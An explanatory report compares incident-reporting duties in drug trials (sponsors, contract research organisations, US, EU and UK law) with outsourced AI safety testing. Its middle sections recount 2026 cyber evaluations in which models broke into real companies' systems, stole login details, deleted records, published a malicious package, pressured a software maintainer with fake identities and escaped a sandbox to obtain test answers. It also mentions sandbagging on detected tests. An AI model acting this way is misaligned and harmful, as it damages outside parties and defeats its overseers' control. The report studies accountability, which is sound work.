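# Who must report when outsourced AI safety testing goes wrong: lessons from drug sponsors and contract research organisations

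## How testing is outsourced in drug trials and in AI

In outsourced safety testing, the maker of a product has another organisation carry out some or all of the tests of how dangerous the product is. Drug companies have tested medicines this way for decades, and AI companies started more recently. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test its models before release, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

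The organisation that runs a test sees what happens in it, but the company that ordered it usually owns the product, deals with the authorities and has a large say in what is published. If the test harms someone or its results are worthless, each can assume that the other will report it. Drug regulators have detailed rules for reporting such problems. AI testing had no settled rule in 2026, when models being tested in an outside evaluator's environment broke into real companies' systems. It is an open question who should have to report such an event, and to whom.

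### A drug trial from contract to report

A company that wants to test a new drug for high blood pressure on 600 patients in 30 hospitals is the trial's sponsor. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the part of the US federal regulations that governs trials of unapproved drugs, defines a sponsor as whoever starts a trial and takes responsibility for it. A sponsor company does not treat the patients itself. It applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, and may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold, which delays a trial or suspends one already running.

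The company has chemists but nobody to visit 30 hospitals, so it hires a contract research organisation (CRO), an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations. Sponsors once did most of this work in-house and contracted out single tasks. *Current practice and perspectives in CRO oversight*, based on a survey of German drug companies, describes a trend towards handing whole studies to one full-service CRO. CROs are commercial firms, and *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*, which draws lessons from a large international trial, warns that assumptions about what a CRO's contract includes can leave gaps in the service. In the imagined trial, the contract gives the CRO two jobs, monitoring the hospitals and handling safety reports. Under US rules, the transfer must be in writing, and the sponsor keeps any duty the document doesn't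 list.

An investigator, the doctor under whose direction patients receive the drug, runs the trial at each hospital. Before starting, the investigator signs a statement promising to follow the protocol (the trial's written plan), supervise the work personally and report adverse events to the sponsor. An ethics committee must also approve the protocol and the consent documents before any patient enrols. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of the international standard for trials, recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside medical science and one from outside the hospital. Only members independent of both the investigator and the sponsor should vote. The committee keeps reviewing the trial while it runs.

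In the fourth month a patient develops liver failure and needs hospital care. This counts as a serious adverse event, which is one that causes death, threatens life, requires hospital care, or causes lasting disability or similar harm, whether or not the drug caused it. The investigator must report it to the sponsor immediately, with an opinion on whether the drug could be the cause. In this trial the contract assigns the sponsor's safety reporting to the CRO, so the report goes to the CRO's safety desk. The CRO's doctors check the event against the investigator's brochure, which lists the drug's known risks. Liver failure is not listed and the evidence points to the drug, so the CRO must notify the FDA and every investigator in the trial before a fixed deadline. The investigator separately tells the ethics committee about the unexpected risk. The FDA can let the trial continue or order a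 hold.

After the last patient finishes the trial, the investigators send their final reports and the sponsor evaluates the results. The international standard also calls for the trial to be listed in a public register and its results to be posted publicly.

### An AI evaluation from access to results

An AI developer has roughly the same role as the sponsor of a drug trial, because it makes the product and arranges the test. Suppose a developer is a few weeks from releasing a model and wants to know how well the model can break into computer networks. The developer brings in an external evaluator, which signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets access to an early version of the model.

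The version under test often has weaker safeguards than the one the public will use. Developers normally add classifiers to a model, filters that detect and block dangerous activity. A test with the filters on mostly measures the filters, so the developer may switch them off to find out what the model itself can do. OpenAI had organisations in cybersecurity and biosafety test models with and without such protections, and gave several other organisations access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Reading it can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming because it has detected a test.

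The evaluator then builds the test environment. For a break-in test, this is usually a cyber range, a simulated network with made-up companies on it. The task is usually a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find a piece of secret text hidden on another machine. The model works as an agent, which means it issues a command, reads the result and tries the next thing, for many steps without a human in between. The evaluator repeats the exercise because one attempt shows little. In one evaluation in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made 122 runs with seven models (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Afterwards, the evaluator reviews the transcripts and sends its findings to the developer, which considers them when deciding whether to release the model. The developer may also publish a summary in the system card, a document about the model's abilities, risks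 and tests.

The division of work between developer and contractor varies from one test to the next. According to OpenAI (2026), the security start-up Irregular ran tests on OpenAI's models in an environment that Irregular was supposed to have sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplied the instructions to the model and Irregular supplied the environment. Neither company knew that the machines had a live internet connection. Anthropic also had the transcripts. A reporting rule addressed only to "whoever runs the test" would be hard to apply to that arrangement.

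Some outside assessment involves no such environment. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than repeat them. It also asks subject-matter experts to try a model on problems from their fields and score the answers. Both methods can find errors, but neither requires the outsider to run an autonomous agent on its own machines, which is what creates the risk to strangers.

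In drug trials, an ethics committee approves a test before it starts, but neither company's account describes an outside body that does this for AI. There is also no separate investigator. The evaluator does the work of the CRO and also watches the test, as the hospital doctor does in a drug trial. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that AI evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in or commissions and pays for them.

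### Vendors, non-profits and government institutes

External evaluators fall into three kinds, and they differ in who pays, who controls the test environment and who may publish.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes the vendor Irregular as a start-up that top AI labs trust to evaluate their most advanced systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says it runs controlled simulations for those labs before they release a model. In this kind of work, the vendor builds the test environment and the developer pays. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in cash or credit for using its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. The developer also largely controls publication. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI let an assessor use its work in non-commercial research only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing,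 and they treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it requires approval for reasons of confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has approved several reports this way, including one by Irregular on GPT-5.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies but uses free access to their models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR evaluated internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had shared, and it relied on the companies for information about how they used and monitored those models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies could still redact their own non-public information, and until they had approved its use, they could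 leave the project without anyone announcing it. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement, for example in how hard it pushed back on redactions. Refusing a developer's money makes an evaluator less dependent, but an evaluator that needs the developer's models still has a reason to avoid annoying the developer.

AISI is a government tester, funded by taxpayers (CIR Magazine, *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*). It runs tests on its own research systems, decides whether to connect them to the internet, and can switch off developers' classifiers because the developers treat it as a trusted partner. It therefore had much more control over its test environment than METR had over the companies' information, though like METR it tests other organisations' models. When its July evaluation went wrong, AISI published its own account.

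An assessment described as "external" can still be largely under the developer's control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid it, set the scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, which may further blur the line between internal and external testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* already finds tension over what such evaluators may publish.

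Access affects reporting as much as money does. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most evaluators get only black-box access, so they can send a model inputs and read its outputs but cannot examine its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) observes that evaluators also tend to get limited technical information and little time. An evaluator in that position may notice something odd but be unable to tell whether it was a fault in its own test environment or a trait of the model that the developer would urgently want to know about.

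### Four meanings of owning a report

People in both fields talk about who "owns" an incident report, which can mean at least four different jobs. Different organisations can do these jobs. In the case of the patient with liver failure, for example, the sponsor could have hired one contractor to assess cases and another to send reports.

| Job | What it involves | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|
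| Noticing | Seeing the event, or finding traces of it later | The investigator at the hospital |
| Deciding | Judging whether the event meets the definition of something reportable | The firm that assesses cases |
| Telling | Sending the report to those who should have it | The CRO that sends reports |
| Answering | Facing the consequences if no report goes out | The sponsor |

The last row needs a qualification. Under the international standard, the sponsor keeps overall responsibility for work it transfers to a CRO, but in the United States the FDA can also act against a CRO that fails to carry out a duty it accepted in writing.

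Each job has different requirements. Noticing a problem requires access to the patient or, in an AI test, to transcripts and network logs. Deciding whether it is reportable requires knowledge of both the product and the legal definition. Telling someone requires knowing whom to contact and being allowed to contact them, which a confidentiality clause may prevent. Nobody has to answer for the problem unless a law or contract names them. If an AI test reaches a stranger's website, the website's owner might notice first, the evaluator might pass on the news and the developer might judge whether the event was reportable, but there might be nobody who has to answer for it.

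This is why a general statement of responsibility can leave open who must report an incident. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That commitment covers repairs, such as better monitoring and closer checks on vendors, but doesn't establish who would inform a victim the next time. OpenAI addressed reporting more directly by promising clearer processes for incident notification and escalation, though these still depend on somebody noticing the incident.

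### Harm, unreliable results and facts owed to the public

Who should receive a report depends on what went wrong. The most obvious case is harm, such as a patient's liver failure or a model's intrusion into a company's database. In an AI test, such an event is a testing incident, meaning that the test went beyond its agreed scope or harmed someone outside it. The people at risk and anyone who can stop the test need to hear about it quickly.

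A test that harms no one can also produce results that no one should trust. A hospital might invent blood-pressure readings, or an evaluator might set up a task wrongly and so misjudge what a model can do. AISI found that in a number of runs in its July evaluation, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. This may have encouraged the agent to go out of bounds, and it also affects what those runs can show about the model's ability to solve the challenge as intended. The people who need to know about such a defect are those about to rely on the results, such as a developer deciding on release or a regulator deciding on approval.

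The public also has a claim to some facts even when a test goes well. These include a drug trial's registration and results and, arguably, a plain statement of which outsiders tested an AI model, what access they had, and what they found. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that system cards vary widely in how they describe outside testing and often omit the methods.

Notification means telling a particular party, such as a client, a regulator or a victim, while disclosure means telling the public. Before AISI published its report, it notified GitHub, the software-hosting platform on which its agents had acted, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted. A developer could also do one without the other, by telephoning every victim and publishing nothing, or by publishing a blog post that a victim never reads. The timing differs too, because a company whose passwords have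 leaked needs to know the same day, whereas publishing the details early could show other attackers how to get in. Anthropic notified its evaluation partner and the affected organisations before it published, did not name the organisations, and withheld most of the transcripts to protect them.

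## The 2026 testing breaches: who knew and who told whom

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. One evaluator, Irregular, had built the environment for all of these tests. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular is a Tel Aviv company, formerly called Pattern Labs, that raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months. The developers found out because Anthropic searched its old test records. The public found out in stages between 30 July and 18 September.

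### Tests with an unintended internet connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises set on the networks of invented companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but their machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and OpenAI to a misconfigured test environment. Google's case had the same origin. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, according to Irregular, Google's Gemini model was never supposed to be able to get online.

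The false instruction mattered because test networks usually contain realistic details, so a convincing company website does not prove that the exercise has ended. A model told that everything is simulated may treat any machine it reaches as a legitimate target. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden text.

A coincidence made things worse, because the name Irregular had invented for its simulated company matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but the check missed this site, which was little known. Irregular also points out that the models had the intended target's internal addresses, but these only identified the right target and didn't rule out others. Most runs stayed inside the simulation. In four of Anthropic's runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company,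 found the real one online and attacked that instead.

Anthropic reported the most damage. In those four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped. In Anthropic's fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.

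The other developers reported less. OpenAI's model exploited one real website, again because its domain matched the name of the invented target, and then found and used login details for the same site. Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Gemini entered three companies' systems, one by guessing passwords and two by using publicly available login details. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) relays reports that Gemini retrieved no information from them.

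Adding up these cases would not give a reliable number of victims because, according to Irregular, different models attacked the same real domain. Irregular also says the incident involved "a few" of its customers, so the domain's owner may have been due a warning from several developers as well as from Irregular. Without coordination, such an owner could receive several partial accounts of the same problem, or no warning at all because each company expects another to give it.

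### From Hugging Face to four developers

The discovery began with a separate incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. During an internal OpenAI test, models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They broke into Hugging Face's live systems to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it publicly. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

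OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations, but reached only two of them. This led Irregular to tell OpenAI on Wednesday 29 July, within eight days of the announcement, about another incident involving OpenAI's own models.

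Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to a company statement quoted in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (Irish Times, 2026) dates Google's notification to the end of July. Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four developers, but in Anthropic's case, the developer told Irregular.

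| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems; nobody notices until August |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic will report in July takes place |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops its cyber evaluations |
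| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, reaching two of the three |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the other affected developers |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| Early August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 7 August | The press reports that Irregular will not say whether other clients were affected |
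| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

The victims could not be relied on to alert anyone. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the activity. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but the removal did not lead anyone back to the test. By September, Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties.

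Irregular had not caught the problem either. It runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually in 48 to 72 hours. It estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The logs are also hard to monitor because ordinary security tools flag much of what models are meant to do in a hacking test. This explains why a reviewer might miss one bad action, but it is a weaker explanation for failing to notice an internet connection, which someone could have tested for before the first run.

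Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, but its AI-driven search for relevant transcripts missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which included the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this process found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A developer that had stopped after the July search would have reported an incomplete count in good faith.

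### Where the time went

Some of the delays below are ranges because several companies gave only a month for an event, or no date. "Knowledge" means the day the developer identified the incident or heard about it from Irregular.

| Developer and incident | Event to knowledge | Knowledge to notifying victims | Knowledge to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents reported in July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
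| Anthropic, January incident | 6 to 8 months | No date given | 9 to 39 days |
| OpenAI, test at Irregular | No event date given | No date given | 6 days |
| Meta | No event date given | No date given | About a week |
| Google | 8 to 13 weeks | No date given | About 7 weeks |

For Anthropic, nearly all the delay came before it discovered the incidents. A rule requiring it to warn victims on the day it identified an incident would have brought the warnings forward by three days, while reading the transcripts as the tests ran could have brought them forward by months. There was also time to intervene during the tests, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

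Any deadline that starts when a company learns of an event depends on what counts as knowledge. Anthropic had relevant transcripts in its records long before anyone there recognised what they showed. If knowledge means that a person has understood the problem, the reporting period for the April incident would have started in late July, and a company that never reviewed its transcripts would never face a deadline.

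Google had known about the incidents for about seven weeks when it publicly confirmed them, 16 to 20 weeks after the break-ins. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) includes a statement from Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, that the company ensured the three affected entities were made aware. The victims may therefore have been told well before the public, but without a date for those warnings, outsiders cannot tell whether they heard within hours or weeks.

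### What Irregular left unanswered

By 7 August, three developers had publicly connected their incidents to Irregular. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) describes asking the company whether other clients had been affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give further details.

Irregular's later statements make that answer look worse. In September its spokesperson said it had notified all relevant labs in late July, so by its own account it already knew about Google when it declined to answer. Confidentiality may explain the refusal, since a vendor could reasonably let a client announce its own incident. But when Irregular published its findings later in August, it said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google did not comment until 18 September. Anyone reading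 the findings in August had good reason to believe that the list of affected developers was complete.

Irregular also avoided giving a total number of incidents. It said the public disclosures concerned one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic had described three different scenarios in July, with different victims. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that several incidents can share a root cause without becoming one incident. He also criticised the lack of dates and of named people responsible for the fixes.

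Both ways of counting are useful. An engineer fixing the environment may need only one report about the open connection, but each organisation whose systems a model entered needs to know what happened to its own data, which a single report organised around the cause could easily leave out.

Irregular stated that it had ensured the affected third parties were notified, so The Record went too far in writing that the company had not said whether it had notified them. Irregular did not specify who contacted them, when, or what they were told. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had informed regulators, which the law may or may not have required.

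Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests safely but gave no publication date, and coverage up to September shows no sign of it. Commenting on Google's case in September, Irregular said it had resolved all known issues on its side weeks earlier.

The faulty environment also raises doubts about the test results. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in evaluations it regularly runs before releasing a model. An open internet connection could have raised a model's score by giving it information the test was supposed to withhold, or lowered it by sending the model after the wrong target. A few affected runs among thousands might barely change a score, but an outsider cannot tell without knowing how the evaluators graded those runs and how many others used the connection harmlessly. None of the accounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular published in July and August mentions correcting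 or withdrawing a result, or confirming that the results still stood. No such correction by Meta or Google is publicly known either.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had an incident of its own in the same weeks. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but it failed to anticipate how they would use that access. AISI acknowledged that it had not reassessed the risk quickly enough as models improved.

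The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The monitoring was not designed to watch the evaluation, so it caught the problem only after some of the activity had taken place. AISI still discovered the activity within three days, whereas discovery took months at Irregular.

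AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, although it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Unlike the two organisations that Anthropic reached, some of the people targeted had therefore noticed that something was wrong, even if they could not have known that a government test was behind it.

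OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert. Irregular had told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. AISI had already stopped its own tests, so the delay did not leave those agents running. But OpenAI might have been testing the same model elsewhere under similar conditions, and an earlier warning could have prompted it to check. AISI spent the intervening days reviewing all the runs. It could have sent a brief warning on 28 July and a fuller report after the review.

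The two developers' cases also overlapped, because one of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view. An evaluator cannot explain that event to OpenAI without revealing something about the other developer's model, which a confidentiality agreement might restrict. In its account, OpenAI referred only to "another lab", whereas AISI named both companies and both models.

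AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after detection. Pinsent Masons describes an accompanying 35-page technical report that set out five possible contributing factors. AISI said it had contacted other affected parties besides GitHub. Its account included most of the information missing from Irregular's, including the number of runs, the dates and the models involved. This may be because AISI is a public body and doesn't have to wait for paying clients to make their own announcements.

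### Competing accounts of responsibility

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). It said incorrect instructions had led the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It also accepted that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and monitored the tests more closely.

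Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. Its researchers had since rerun the models from various points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now called the behaviour misaligned and identified two problems: reasoning biased towards continuing the task, and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish it.

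The reruns also weakened one of July's more reassuring findings. Anthropic had emphasised that its internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but in most of the reruns the same model carried on attacking. Anthropic said its early analysis had suffered from its wish to publish quickly. The explanation of the models' behaviour did need more time, but the facts about who had been attacked were useful immediately, and waiting for the full analysis would have kept them from other developers and the public for another six weeks.

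Google's reasoning was almost the opposite. It told the press that it had not disclosed its incidents because it did not regard them as misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge and the Wall Street Journal. Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and argued that Gemini had acted appropriately by stopping when it realised the companies were real. Stopping probably did limit the damage, but a company whose password a model has guessed needs to change it whatever the model's reasoning, and Google did contact the companies. Misalignment is also a weak test for public disclosure because the developer makes the judgement itself, and Anthropic's judgement of its own incidents changed in six weeks.

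OpenAI and Meta attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing. OpenAI also promised to review its approach to outside tests, including how it agrees on their scope and isolation. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Irregular blamed a human oversight for the clash of names and said it would work with customers on a clearer process for documenting how each test is set up.

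These explanations are largely compatible. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. In Anthropic's case, either company could have discovered the mismatch by checking whether a test machine could reach the internet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular did not say in their July and August accounts who was supposed to make that check.

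## Delegating a task without giving up responsibility

When a contract doesn't say whose job a task is, American and European drug law both assign it to the sponsor. They differ on tasks the contract does cover. In the United States, a sponsor can pass the legal duty to a CRO along with the work, while in the European Union the sponsor stays responsible for any work it passes on.

### Written transfer in the United States

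In the United States, section 312.52 of the federal regulations, as published by eCFR, lets a sponsor transfer "responsibility for any or all of the obligations" in the rules on unapproved drugs to a CRO in writing. One general sentence is enough to transfer everything. If the sponsor hands over only some duties, the document must describe each of them, and the sponsor keeps the rest.

The regulations on sponsors then apply to the CRO for the duties it has accepted, and the FDA can take the same action against it as against a sponsor. A CRO that agreed to monitor hospitals but never did could not defend itself by arguing that the trial belonged to the sponsor.

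An FDA inspector who finds that nobody performed a duty can also look up who had accepted it. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* require the sponsor's application to name the CRO, identify the study, and either list the transferred duties or state that the sponsor has transferred them all.

The rule is less clear about what the sponsor remains responsible for after a transfer. No sentence in Section 312.52 holds the sponsor responsible for a duty a CRO has accepted. Another section requires sponsors to ensure proper monitoring, but a sponsor may transfer that obligation too. As worded, the rule therefore lets a sponsor transfer responsibility as well as the task. This gives the contractor a strong reason to do the work but leaves the sponsor with a weaker reason to check it.

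Ann Meeker O'Connell, then an acting associate director at the FDA, said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011) that sponsors run into trouble when there is "a lack of clarity in the transfer of obligations". Sponsors also cause problems by supervising too little during the work, according to the article. These are one official's impressions, not a count of failures, but they suggest that a written transfer prevents confusion only if it is well drafted and someone continues to supervise the work.

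### Delegation in the European Union

Article 71 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) allows a sponsor to delegate any or all of its tasks, by written contract, to a person, company or institution. The delegation is "without prejudice to the responsibility of the sponsor", particularly for the safety of participants and the reliability of the data, so even a sponsor that delegates every task remains fully responsible.

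Before the regulation, a 2005 EU directive, in a chapter titled *Good Clinical Practice for the Design, Conduct, Recording and Reporting*, already let sponsors delegate all their functions while keeping them responsible for the conduct of the trial and the final data. The *Q&A* from Lægemiddelstyrelsen, the Danish medicines agency, also includes the reporting of side effects and results in the sponsor's overall responsibility. A sponsor that hires a CRO to send safety reports is therefore still responsible for any that never arrive.

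The CRO can still be liable, because Article 75 leaves the civil and criminal liability of sponsors, investigators and contractors unchanged. A patient harmed by a CRO's negligence, for example, may be able to sue it under national law. But the articles on sponsors contain no equivalent of the American rule that makes the CRO answerable to the regulator in the sponsor's place. If a trial stops meeting the requirements, a member state can suspend it, revoke its authorisation or make the sponsor change it, but these measures affect a careless CRO mainly through the sponsor.

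A sponsor cannot avoid its obligations by being based outside the EU either. It must normally appoint a legal representative inside the EU, who is responsible for ensuring that the sponsor meets those obligations. Anything the authorities send to the representative counts as sent to the sponsor. For some trials, member states may accept a contact person instead.

### A contract with one duty missing

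Suppose the company testing its blood-pressure drug in 30 hospitals drafts a contract that covers monitoring and two parts of safety reporting but accidentally omits the duty to tell investigators about newly discovered risks. The last two columns show who answers to the regulator for each duty.

| Duty | What the contract provides | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the investigators | The sponsor keeps it | Sponsor | Sponsor |
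| Monitoring the hospitals | The CRO takes it on | CRO | Sponsor, though the CRO does the work |
| Reviewing reports of serious adverse events | The CRO takes it on | CRO | Sponsor, though the CRO does the work |
| Reporting unexpected reactions to the authorities | The CRO takes it on | CRO | Sponsor, though the CRO does the work |
| Telling all investigators about new risks | Nothing | Sponsor | Sponsor |

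When a patient develops liver failure, the CRO reviews the case and reports it to the authorities. It does not warn the other 29 hospitals, because its contract doesn't mention them. The sponsor doesn't warn them either, because it believes it has paid the CRO to handle all safety reporting. A doctor at another hospital keeps giving the drug to a patient whose liver is already weak.

In both the US and the EU, the duty to warn stays with the sponsor. The FDA can act against the sponsor because the written transfer did not include that duty. In the EU, the sponsor must keep the investigator's brochure up to date with new safety information, and no contract could have relieved it of that responsibility.

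US and EU rules differ if the CRO instead forgets a duty that the contract does include, such as reporting the liver failure to the authorities. The FDA could then treat the CRO as it would a sponsor. In the EU, the sponsor would be responsible for the missing report, even if it could later recover money from the CRO for breach of contract.

Under the American rules, a contract that transferred "all obligations" in one sentence would have made the CRO responsible for the forgotten warning too, along with any other duties neither side had thought of when signing. A CRO therefore has good reason to insist on a list, while a sponsor might prefer the general sentence. In the EU, the wording would affect who had to do the work and who could sue whom, but the sponsor would stay responsible.

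A default rule like this determines who is to blame, but the sponsor may still not know beforehand that it holds the duty. Drafting the table from the full list of legal duties, rather than from the services the CRO sells, would help more, because the sponsor could then see the empty entry before the first patient enrolled.

### What the 2025 guideline adds

A sponsor may now deal with many firms besides a CRO. The current international standard for trials, *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025), defines a "service provider" as any person or organisation, commercial or academic, whose services a sponsor or investigator uses to carry out trial activities. The standard is published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings drug regulators and industry associations together to agree on common rules. UCSF's *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Provider Changes* (2026),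 a university summary for researchers, gives central laboratories, data management companies and suppliers of electronic systems as examples of service providers.

The guideline also leaves the sponsor with any activities it doesn't specifically transfer, and keeps it ultimately responsible for those it does. It says that before hiring a provider, the sponsor should assess whether the provider can do the job, using information such as its written procedures and performance figures. The parties should have an agreement in place before the work starts and update it if the transferred work changes significantly. The agreement should also give the sponsor's auditors and government inspectors direct access to the provider's records.

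During the trial, the provider should report to the sponsor any incident that "might have an impact" on participants' safety or the trial's results. It need not be sure that the incident did any damage. *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, lists this explicit reporting duty among the changes in the new version. In the imagined trial, the CRO would have to tell the sponsor about the liver failure even though its contract omitted the warning to hospitals. The sponsor might still fail to pass the news on, but it could no longer claim that it hadn't known.

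ICH also extends the sponsor's oversight to important work that a provider subcontracts. This fills a possible gap in the American rule, which defines a CRO as an independent contractor "with the sponsor". A software firm hired by the CRO has no contract with the sponsor, so it may fall outside that definition. To supervise such a firm, the sponsor would need the CRO to include the same access rights and incident-reporting duty in the subcontract.

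If a provider's serious failures continue despite attempts to fix them, the sponsor should consider removing it from the trial. A sponsor that does so should promptly notify the regulator and the ethics committee, so that it cannot replace the provider without their knowledge.

A service provider may rely on its existing quality system, even one designed for other purposes, if it suits the trial. The sponsor should match its supervision to the risk, so a firm that prints appointment cards needs less supervision than one that decides which adverse events to report.

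The guideline's legal force varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, the general principles and the first annex, which has the detailed rules for most trials, took effect on 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. A second annex, on less conventional designs such as decentralised trials, will take effect on 15 January 2027. EU law requires sponsors and investigators to take "appropriate account" of the guideline, which is a weaker duty than complying with every provision. Health Canada (2025) set 1 April 2026 as its starting date and urged companies to comply fully by then.

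The United States published the guideline as a recommendation in September 2025. The FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, states that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities unless they cite a specific law or regulation. The regulation in section 312.52 lets a sponsor transfer responsibility, but the guidance recommends that the sponsor keep it. A sponsor in a dispute could rely on the regulation, but would be going against the FDA's published view of good practice.

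The United Kingdom went further and made the principles legally binding on 28 April 2026. *Clinical trials for medicines*, guidance from the UK regulator, the MHRA, explains that they bind anyone who performs a sponsor's functions, whether the sponsor itself or someone acting under an arrangement with it. Under one of the principles, the sponsor keeps overall responsibility. A British CRO is therefore directly answerable, as in the United States, while its client remains responsible, as elsewhere in Europe.

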